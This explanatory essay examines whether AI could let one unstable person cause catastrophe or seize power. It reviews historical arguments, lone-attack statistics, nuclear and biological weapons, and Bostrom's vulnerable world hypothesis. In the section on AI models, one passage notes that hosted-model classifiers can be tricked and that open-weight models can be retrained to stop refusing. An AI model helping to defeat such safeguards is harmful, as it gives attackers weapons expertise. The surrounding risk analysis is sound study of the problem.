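# Could one unstable person gain catastrophic power through AI? Individual reach, the speed of spread, and what the record so far shows

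## The argument and where it came from

For at least 25 years, some scientists and technologists have warned that technology keeps increasing the harm one person can do. A person with a rifle can kill more people than a person with a knife, and a person with a truck bomb can kill even more. If tools keep improving, one person may some day be able to do harm on the scale of a country or the whole world, and sooner or later somebody unstable or malicious will have those tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the worry more pressing because it could give people expertise they lack, and because software is far easier to copy and move than uranium. AI might therefore increase the harm one person can do more, and faster, than nuclear or biological weapons did.

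The argument centers on *individual reach*, the greatest harm one person can cause, acting alone, with the tools available at a given time. It has four premises and a conclusion, which are easier to judge separately.

1. Individual reach grows as technology improves.
2. AI raises individual reach further, either for many people at once or enormously for one.
3. Some people would use that power to cause a catastrophe.
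4. Defences will not be ready in time.

Therefore a catastrophe of this kind is likely eventually.

People who make the argument can say catastrophe will happen "eventually" without naming a year, because a small yearly chance that never shrinks adds up to near certainty. But if defences improve and the yearly chance falls fast enough, the total can stay small for ever, and the conclusion fails. So the premise about defences is a claim about timing, specifically about the *exposure window*, the time between attackers gaining a capability and defenders having an adequate defence against it.

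The premise about motive is the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only one person among eight billion who is both willing and able. The premises about technology are harder to satisfy, and the argument fails if any one premise is false. Individual reach could stop growing, or AI could turn out to help with the easy parts of an attack but not the hard ones.

Critics most often reply that no such catastrophe has happened, without addressing the argument's premises. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old and genetic engineering is more than 50, and no lone attacker has used either to cause a catastrophe. Supporters answer that such tools are only now becoming accessible to individuals, so past decades are a poor guide to the coming ones.

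### How the argument developed

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) gave the argument its modern form. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay in *Wired* magazine that April. It contrasted nuclear weapons, which required scarce materials and closely guarded information, with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Joy thought that anyone with the right knowledge could misuse the newer technologies without a large facility, and that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. Joy expected the result to be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy also considered a breakthrough in molecule-by-molecule manufacturing quite likely within 20 years, but none had happened by 2020.

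In the 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation a 50 percent chance of suffering, within the coming century, a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees called it unlikely that everyone would die, though the figure is often repeated as a forecast of extinction. Rees told the interviewers that a small fraction of people have always had destructive urges, but that each of them might now do more damage to a more interconnected society. According to the reviewer Campbell, Rees expects in the book that thousands or even millions of individuals will soon be able to make biological or chemical weapons. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the even odds "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork", which seems fair because they aren't based on a calculation.

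Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expressed the idea as a parody of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. In the version given in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The line was in circulation by October 2015, when readers of Bruce Schneier's security blog (2015) criticized it. One objected that resources matter more than intelligence, since a person might find a nuclear bomb design online and still never get the plutonium. Another said that most of the new tools are held by people who repair damage and will stop anyone who causes it.

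Even so, the joke shows how a slow, steady fall in difficulty can mean a very fast rise in the *capable population*, the number of people able to carry out a given catastrophic act. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145 and about one in 44 scores above 130. At Yudkowsky's rate, the IQ threshold would take 22 and a half years to fall from 145 to 130, and the number of people above it would grow about 17-fold in that time.

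The argument reached a large public on 22 June 2023, at a sold-out debate in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity or its civilisation. Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, credits the debate with the image of a "blast radius" that grew from the stone age to the nuclear age and that AI might extend to everyone.

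Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed the four speakers beforehand, and the recordings show where they disagreed. Tegmark brought up mass shooters, who already want to kill as many people as possible, and asked what they would do with a superintelligent assistant. Bengio thought it "almost certain" that once very powerful AI was easy to get, somebody would direct it towards a major catastrophe, on purpose or through misunderstanding.

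LeCun disputed the premise about defences. He accepted that bad actors exist but argued that they would not win, because societies have always had countermeasures and the good people are more numerous, better funded and will have the more powerful AI. Mitchell disputed the claim that AI adds much to what a malicious person can do. She considered the bad actor the only plausible route to existential disaster, but doubted that AI gives such a person a new way to destroy humanity, because any attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology.

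Another reply in the debate was that past technologies had not caused the disasters people feared. People often confuse two versions of this reply. Griffiths suggested to Mitchell that regulation had so far kept CRISPR, a cheap method of editing genes, from becoming the threat many had feared. Mitchell agreed, and expected governments to manage the same with AI. In this version, the danger was real and people acted to contain it, so they will have to do so again. The other version is that fears of new technology have usually been overblown. Commenters in an online discussion of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, disagreed about whether LeCun or Mitchell had relied on it. One commenter considered the deadlier weapons of the past weak evidence for danger from AI, and past overblown hype weak evidence against it. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from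 trends alone, since both sides extrapolate from tools that could not do a scientist's work.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. One section takes its title, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Joy. Joy wrote about three technologies, while Amodei focuses on AI because it speeds up the others. He fears above all that AI will bring together the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use it, which one person rarely has now. He does not expect an attack the moment one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and across millions of people.

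Readers can discount such a warning when it comes from the head of an AI company. Mitchell had remarked in 2023 that it is "great marketing" to call your own system powerful enough to destroy humanity. But Amodei also asks for laws that would bind Anthropic, and his answer to LeCun's point about defenders can be judged apart from his motives. He argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across huge numbers of people, so much of the damage is done before the better-funded defenders can act. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders with good AI might keep up. If he is right, having more AI than the attackers would protect people better against cyberattacks than against pathogens.

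### The power to destroy and the power to rule

"Outsized power" can mean the power to destroy or the power to rule, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two. The power to destroy is the ability to kill or wreck on a vast scale, and it doesn't require anyone's obedience. The power to rule is the ability to impose one's will on people who can't stop it.

Joy's essay already contains both fears. Joy warns of "extreme individuals" and also quotes a long passage about a future in which machines do all the work, a "tiny elite" controls the machines, and everyone else is superfluous. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

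The power to destroy tends to spread, because a recipe or a program works equally well however many people have it, and each new owner is one more person who might use it. The power to rule is more likely to concentrate, since it depends on having what others lack. For example, a fleet of armed drones can subdue a population only as long as no rival has a fleet to match. An unstable person could therefore be dangerous either as one of thousands of capable attackers or as the only person with a particular capability.

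Amodei discusses the two dangers separately and thinks the seizure of power probably deserves much more worry than destruction by individuals. Today's autocrats need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that check. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let one person or a handful run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those to watch, followed by democratic governments and AI companies, including his own. The lone attacker gains in much the same way as the autocrat. Large-scale harm used to require an organisation, whose members could refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police, and AI may do the work of those members.

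The speed at which a capability spreads affects the power to destroy and the power to rule differently. If a capability takes ten years to spread from its first holders to everyone else, vaccine makers, software companies and police can prepare while few people are able to attack. But the first holders could also use those ten years, when nobody can match them, to gain power over everyone else. If the same capability spreads in six months, nobody dominates for long, but a great many people can attack a world that has had only half a year to prepare. Keeping powerful AI in few hands therefore lowers the risk of destruction but raises the risk of domination. OpenAI's founders and their critics were already arguing over this trade-off in 2015.

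The pace of invention is separate from the pace of spread. A sudden leap by one developer is bad both because it catches defenders unprepared and because it gives that developer a lead over every rival. Amodei worries that such a lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

### What AI models are, and what they can do in late 2026

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by having a computer work through enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights until the model predicts and responds well. A *hosted model*'s weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests that the developer can monitor and refuse. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the file, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, beyond the developer's control. As of December 2026, the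 strongest models are hosted, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. The strongest models also work as agents, taking many steps on their own toward a goal and using a web browser, a programming environment or other software. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

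That last ability shows how quickly AI is advancing. In January Amodei wrote only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. He listed proving unsolved theorems as one mark of "powerful AI", the level at which he thinks AI becomes a danger to civilisation as a whole. Such a system would outdo a Nobel laureate in most fields, work unsupervised for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies may extend an individual's reach as much as the intelligence does, since one person could then command the labour of a large institute.

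Which safeguards can hold depends on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run a second program, a classifier, that detects and blocks weapons-related biology in its models' output. The classifier accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, and Amodei notes that not every company uses one and that nothing obliges a company to continue. A user of a hosted model has to trick the classifier, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without one and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the file.

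## How much harm one person can do, and whether it has grown

Individual reach is the most harm one person could do alone. Past attacks show only that it was at least as high as the harm done by the worst of them. If nobody who had the means wanted to use them fully, true reach was higher. It is therefore hard to use the record of attacks to confirm or refute the premise that individual reach grows with technology.

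"Alone" also needs careful defining, because nobody makes every tool from scratch. A man who drives a truck into a crowd depends on the people who built the truck, but none of them had to agree to the attack, so those deaths count fully toward individual reach. An airline pilot who crashes a plane on purpose could never have bought one. He had control of it only because an airline trained him, checked him and put him in charge, and the airline could have taken the job away. A ruler who orders the bombing of a city needs thousands of people to keep obeying until the bombs fall, and any of them might refuse.

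Airlines can screen their pilots to help prevent deliberate crashes, but nobody can thoroughly screen everyone who rents a truck. Software has also created positions of trust in which one person could do very widespread harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded flights, made hospitals cancel operations and did more than $5 billion of damage. That was an accident, but an insider who controlled such an update could presumably cause similar damage on purpose.

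### The "blast radius" figures

At the Munk Debate in 2023, Tegmark argued that the power of technology grows exponentially and that its "blast radius" grows with it. His examples were rocks, bombs, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, according to Video Highlight's summary, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds numbers to this argument. A person with a rock in the stone age might harm 5 people, a person with a bomb a few hundred years ago might harm 100, and a person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 might harm 250,000. A nuclear winter today, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, would harm almost 5 billion people, about 60 percent of humanity. One person misusing AI more powerful than all earlier tools could harm everyone.

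The figures for the rock and the bomb are reasonable guesses about the harm one person could do, but the harm in the 1945 figure took many people. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and a crew of 12 flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima. The 1945 figure also looks high for one weapon, since common estimates of the dead run from about 110,000 to 210,000 for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together. It makes more sense if it includes the injured or covers both bombs.

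The atomic bomb cut the number of people needed to carry out an attack. In March 1945 nearly 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed roughly 100,000 people in one night, and five months later a single plane did comparable harm to Hiroshima. But that single-plane attack depended on an enormous workforce, and only states have had nuclear weapons since. A nuclear winter that starved 5 billion people would take even more cooperation, because it would probably require the United States and Russia to fire a large part of their arsenals at each other.

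These two steps account for nearly all the growth in the series. The figure rises 20-fold from the rock to the bomb, 2,500-fold from the bomb to the nuclear weapon, and 20,000-fold from that to nuclear winter. If states are excluded, the figure rises from 5 people in the stone age to perhaps 200, then jumps to 8 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that this last jump is an assumption, since the figure of 100 percent follows only if AI overshadows every earlier tool.

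Tim Scarfe and David Foster, discussing the debate on the podcast MLST, objected that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would reach everyone. Tegmark had sketched one beforehand, in Griffiths's interviews for The Hub (2023). He said an AI that did a year's research in nine hours could design a biological weapon far sooner than people could, if somebody told it to. His sketch leaves out how anyone would make and release the weapon. It also relied on AI that nobody had in 2023, though current AI is much closer to it.

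Supporters have a better reply to the complaint about states. They can say that nuclear weapons needed a huge workforce, that AI might supply one to anyone, and that they are therefore predicting a shift from states to individuals. They could be right, but this is a claim about what AI can do, and the sequence from rock to hydrogen bomb provides no evidence for it.

### What lone attackers have done

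Real lone attacks have killed far fewer people than the later figures in the series. The table gives some of the best-known cases.

| Attack | Deaths, not counting the attacker | How far the attacker acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Daegu subway fire, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | Alone |
| Oklahoma City truck bomb, United States, 1995 | 168 | With one main helper |
| Germanwings crash, France, 2015 | 149 | Alone, in a plane his employer had entrusted to him |
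| Nice truck attack, France, 2016 | 86 | Alone at the wheel; a court later convicted several associates |
| Oslo bombing and Utøya shooting, Norway, 2011 | 77 | Alone |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | Alone, according to the FBI, with access to an army laboratory |

The 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 into the Atlantic, which killed all 217 people aboard, may also belong among the deadliest cases. American investigators attributed it to the relief first officer's actions, while Egyptian officials blamed a mechanical fault.

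The sophistication of a weapon is a poor guide to how many people it will kill. The anthrax letters took the most scientific skill and killed the fewest people, although their sender may not have been trying to kill as many as possible. The Daegu attacker simply set a fire. Most of his victims were on a second train that pulled in beside the burning one. Its driver left with the key that controlled the doors. A crowded underground station, flammable carriages and a bad decision raised the toll more than anything the attacker brought. Modern technology probably does increase the harm one person can do, because it gathers hundreds of people into trains, planes and towers where one act can kill them all.

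The choice of weapon still matters a good deal. The Rockefeller Institute's *Public Mass Shootings Around the World* counts 52 public mass shootings with ten or more deaths between 2000 and 2022, but only five such stabbings. But firearms are not the deadliest means. *Psychotic symptoms in mass shootings v. mass murders not involving firearms* (Brucato, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,315 mass murders worldwide between 1900 and 2019, excluding war, organised crime and terrorism by states or groups. The shootings killed 5.4 people on average, compared with 13.5 for murders by other means, whose death tolls also varied far more.

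The numbers for most lone attackers are far below those in the table. *What Does the Recent Spate of Lone Wolf Terrorist Attacks Mean?* (Gartenstein-Ross, 2014) reviews the sociologist Ramón Spaaij's data on 198 lone terrorist attacks in 15 Western countries from 1968 to 2010, which killed an average of 0.62 people each. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* describes a newer set of 923 attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024. These killed an average of about one person each, and nearly three-quarters killed nobody. About half of the newer attacks took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, which Spaaij's data didn't cover, so the two averages don't show a trend.

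Terrorism data can also miss the worst cases. Gartenstein-Ross called the Norwegian attack the deadliest by a lone wolf in history and said the next deadliest lone wolf had killed 18 people over several attacks. The Daegu fire had killed more than twice as many people as the Norwegian attack, but it doesn't count as terrorism because it had no political aim.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers in groups are deadlier than lone attackers. In the countries Spaaij studied, terrorist attacks overall averaged 1.6 deaths, well above the figure for lone attackers. USApp's *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe* reports the opposite for the United States, where attackers in groups caused only about 0.6 deaths for every death a lone attacker caused, though most of the differences were marginal. Experienced groups kill more people in total because they attack more often. In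 *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), groups' first deadly attacks killed 6.7 people on average, and attacks by groups with more than 100 earlier attacks killed 5.1.

These are averages, and a group can still do things that no individual has managed. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. But an ordinary terrorist group doesn't multiply a person's reach the way a state does.

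### Whether the worst attacks have become worse

Lone attacks have become more common. According to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of the Self-Radicalised Lone Wolf Terrorist*, attackers with no link to a group carried out under 5 percent of terrorist attacks in the West in the mid-1970s and over 70 percent in 2014–2018. Their share rose partly because organised far-left terrorism declined. PBS's *Lone wolf attacks are becoming more common and more deadly* found that the 2010s had overtaken every earlier decade in American lone-wolf attacks and deaths, even without the Orlando nightclub shooting of 2016. Such totals can rise because more people attack, even if each attacker can do no more harm than before. Spaaij found no increase in deaths per lone attack over four decades, although his data end just before the Norwegian attack.

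The strongest evidence of growing harm comes from American public mass shootings. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) examines 165 of them from 1966 to August 2019, each with at least four deaths. The record rose from 32 deaths at Virginia Tech in 2007 to 49 in Orlando and then 58 in Las Vegas in 2017. The average rose from 6.2 deaths before 2010 to 9.1 afterwards, and the share of shootings with eight or more deaths rose from 15 to 32 percent. The median stayed at five, so the average rose because the worst shootings became much deadlier, not because the typical one did.

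Lankford and Silver attribute this mainly to motive. More shooters want fame, study earlier killers and spend a long time planning to outdo them. Easier access to semi-automatic rifles also plays a part, but the technology was not new. Brucato and colleagues report that several semi-automatic firearms came onto the market around 1970, nearly four decades before Virginia Tech. In American shootings since then, they found an average of 6.4 deaths with semi- or fully automatic weapons and 4.8 with others, a fairly modest difference.

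The amount of harm one person could do had apparently risen decades before anyone did that much, so a record without major attacks should not be very reassuring. Death tolls may also understate the rise, because emergency medicine and police training improved over the same period and saved people who would once have died.

Comparing the worst attacks across a century can mislead. When many more people attack, the worst attack tends to be worse even if nobody's tools improve, just as the tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of 100. For attacks, this effect can be very large. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, found that the sizes of terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2004, measured by the number of people killed or injured, follow a power law with an exponent close to 2. This means the chance that an attack reaches at least size *x* falls roughly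 as 1/*x*, so attacks with at least 200 casualties are about half as common as attacks with at least 100. Among *n* attacks, the expected number that reach size *x* is proportional to *n*/*x*. The largest attack is roughly the size at which that number drops to one, so it grows in proportion to *n*.

Brucato and colleagues counted 203 mass murders from before 1970 and 1,112 from after. If these followed the law Clauset and Young found, the highest death toll in the later period should be about five and a half times the highest in the earlier one, even if tools had not improved. This estimate is rough because Clauset and Young studied mostly groups, and the murder data come from English-language sources that probably miss many older cases.

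The known cases fit that picture fairly well. In 1927 a man killed 44 people in Bath, Michigan, most of them children, when he bombed the local school. In 1955 a man's bomb killed all 44 people on an American airliner. The toll in Daegu was a little over four times as high. If attacks with a few helpers count, the record may not have risen since 1961, when a circus fire in Niterói, Brazil, killed about 500 people. A court convicted a former circus worker and two accomplices of starting the fire, though doubts about the cause remain. Clauset and Young found that the distribution of terrorist attack sizes also changed very little over 37 years.

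### How rules and engineering have lowered reach

One person's capacity for harm can also fall. Lankford and Silver note that no bombing or hijacking in the United States had killed eight or more people since September 2001, despite dozens of attempts, while 23 public mass shootings had. In 1995, a bomb in Oklahoma City had killed 168. Part of the change may be that attackers prefer shootings, which are simpler to prepare than bombings. But the failed attempts suggest that bombings and hijackings had also become harder to carry out. Governments have tried to make them harder. The European Union, for example, has restricted public sales of chemicals used in homemade bombs since 2014.

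Reinforced cockpit doors show how a safeguard against one dangerous person can help another. After the September 2001 attacks, regulators made airlines install the doors, which stopped passengers from forcing their way in. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain. European regulators then recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, but relaxed the advice a year later.

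Fire safety has had clearer success. South Korea replaced the flammable interiors of its subway trains after the Daegu disaster. Nobody died when a man set fire to a moving train in Seoul in May 2025 with about 400 people on board.

### Whether reach can jump without warning

This history supports the critics in the Munk Debate. Cockpit doors and fireproof trains are the kind of countermeasures LeCun was relying on. He also told The Hub that exponential growth in technology always levels off. He was talking about computing, but the worst toll from a lone attack also seems to have leveled off rather than grown exponentially. Mitchell added in the debate that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, since information about weapons is already online. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, support for the motion fell from 67 to 64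 percent, though the voting system failed and the organisers collected the final votes by email.

The best reply to the critics, from the same post, is that rules of thumb from the past work well in stable conditions but mislead people when conditions change. For example, the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War exploded with the force of roughly ten tonnes of TNT, while the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes. Nobody could have predicted that jump by extending the earlier trend, although physicists who understood nuclear fission did see it coming.

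That was a jump in what states could do, but individual reach has jumped too, if we count harms other than deaths. In May 2000 a young man in Manila released the ILOVEYOU worm, which emailed copies of itself to everyone in a victim's address book. It infected millions of computers around the world within days. No one could have done this thirty years earlier, because there were hardly any networked computers to attack.

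The worm copied itself, which was the property Joy had warned about a month earlier. A gunman's toll depends on how long he can keep shooting, and a fire stops when it runs out of fuel, but a self-copying program or a contagious pathogen can keep spreading without further action by its maker. We can therefore learn very little about the worst case for such tools from a century of shootings and arson.

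Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form than the blast radius argument needs. The record shows no steady increase in the harm one person can do. With ordinary tools, the maximum has stayed in the hundreds of deaths for decades, and good engineering sometimes lowers it. The weaker premise is that one person's reach can rise suddenly when a tool spreads by itself or does work that used to require an obedient organisation. AI might do that work and help people make tools that spread by themselves, but the history of lone attacks can neither establish this nor rule it out, so the case for it has to come from studying AI and biology directly.

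## Nuclear and biological weapons compared with AI

Nobody acting alone has built a nuclear bomb or started a pandemic on purpose. A nuclear bomb requires material that very few states can make, while a biological weapon requires practical skill that takes years to build up. AI cannot supply the material, but it might supply some of the skill, so it could matter much more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

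The table compares both weapons with AI models on the properties that affect how many people could use them to do great harm.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Little, because most of the equipment has ordinary uses | Many advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a finished model |
| Cost | Billions of dollars for the first bombs | Affordable equipment, but long and expensive programmes | Very high for training a leading model, low for running a copy |
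| Skill | High | Very high, and mostly learned by doing | High for training, low for use |
| Copying | Designs copy easily, but the material doesn't | Instructions copy easily, but skill doesn't | Weights copy perfectly, and the model's skills come with them |
| Detection | Fairly easy, because the plants are large and specialised | Hard, because the work resembles medical research | Fairly easy for large training centres, very hard for a downloaded model |
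| Harm that spreads by itself | No, apart from fire and fallout | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Yes, in the case of self-copying programs |
| Defence | Deterrence between states, but no reliable shield | Vaccines and treatments, usually after a delay | Monitoring of hosted models and repairs to software, but no way to recall a downloaded file |

### Why nuclear weapons stayed with states

An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either requires expensive, specialised plants that are hard to hide. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought that someone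 who already had the plutonium would need alarmingly little else to make a crude bomb.

Because the material for a bomb was so hard to make, governments could control it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that in the 1960s US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 and that many others could follow as costs fell. Four of the eight (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never built one. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that any terrorist group or individual has ever had one.

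This is good evidence for the reply that Mitchell accepted before the Munk Debate, that people can contain a dangerous technology if they work at it. But physics made the treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors can count the materials needed for a bomb only if those materials are uncommon.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had then realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

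Bostrom considers ways to contain the discovery and finds that each fails. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. The American government could ban nuclear physics, but the researchers who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. A ban on the materials would mean giving up glass, metal and electricity. People might accept even that, along with constant police raids and executions on the spot, after a few cities had been blown up. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

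Bostrom uses the story to define a Type-1 vulnerability. The world has one if some technology is so destructive and easy to use that the people willing to destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves, are extremely likely to devastate it. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. The definition assumes the semi-anarchic default condition, his term for roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch everyone closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, no reliable system exists for solving global problems, and people have a wide range of motives.

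"Devastation" also has a definition, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then alive.

The more a weapon destroys in a single use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom illustrates this with two more scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotonnes. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team working for a year produces a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would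 then probably be destroyed within a few years.

Suppose 300 teams each have a 1 percent chance of building and detonating a bomb that kills 100,000 people. We should expect about three explosions and 300,000 deaths, which would be horrific but far below Bostrom's threshold. If a single success could kill billions instead, the main concern would be the chance that at least one team succeeds. For 300 independent teams, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. So the more destructive a single act is, the harder it must be to carry out if civilisation is to survive.

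A person who could make a hydrogen bomb at home still couldn't bring down civilisation alone, because delivering hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities would be a huge task. Bostrom worries that hundreds of people might each destroy one city. The danger therefore depends on how many people have the capability, as well as on how much damage each could do.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the paper soon after a draft came out, in a post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had often heard that small groups and individuals could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but had never seen a data series that showed it. The post quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than somebody could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's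 at Oxford. He had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

Kelly probably goes too far, given what one person can do with an airliner or a computer worm. Hanson's complaint about the missing data is fair, since the history of lone attacks shows no steady rise. But Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't depend on a trend, because one bad discovery would be enough. Even experts can fail to foresee such a discovery when it is close. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces, who said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

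Hanson also argues that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy. Bostrom's remedies include far more surveillance and stronger global government, and Hanson thinks Bostrom looks for new benefits of such powers without looking equally hard for new dangers. Someone could accept this objection to the remedies and still believe the hypothesis. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

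Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but also proposes an opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which it is extremely unlikely that any discovery will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He sees a range of possible positions between the two. He now thinks that whether a cheap and simple recipe for catastrophe exists depends on more than the laws of physics and the level of technology, though he once thought those alone determined it. For example, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems already deal with it. If he is right, people can make the world less vulnerable without suppressing any discovery, for instance by improving vaccines.

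### Why biological weapons have been so hard to make

A biological catastrophe of this kind is hypothetical, but biological weapons do lack the material barrier that made nuclear weapons controllable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, explained the difference in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Both material and expertise are barriers to a nuclear programme, but only expertise is a barrier to a biological one, because laboratories everywhere use the same equipment for ordinary purposes. She thinks policymakers wrongly applied ideas from nuclear weapons to biology, and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because almost anyone could buy the equipment.

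Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), argues that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and that the results are usually disappointing. Her main evidence is interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet programmes. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and behave unpredictably, so the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. For example, experienced biologists can see that cells are doing well without being able to explain how they can tell. Experience with one organism also doesn't help much with another, so a group that fails with one and switches to another may have to start again.

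States with excellent scientists still took a long time to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union founded an institute called Vector in the 1970s and staffed it with leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told one researcher that they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough. By her count, only these two states ever succeeded, and their success was limited.

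*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive instructions for producing an anthrax weapon that scientists in Russia had already designed. Even with these, the staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. The effort took five years, three of them spent adapting the process to local conditions. Smallpox production ran into the same problem elsewhere.

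She argues that some of this knowledge is spread across a team, with no single member having all of it. When the team breaks up, much of the knowledge is lost. A lone attacker would have no such team, and a secret group would struggle to build one because people who are hiding their work can't freely ask questions or share mistakes. Former weapons scientists sometimes overlook how much they relied on others. Several told her at first that terrorists could easily do what they had done. After she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they decided it wasn't so simple.

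The best-known attempt outside a government was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), from a project led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws on interviews and letters with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, summarises the results. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It tried repeatedly to spread biological agents between 1990 and 1993 but seems to have made nobody ill. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no harm.

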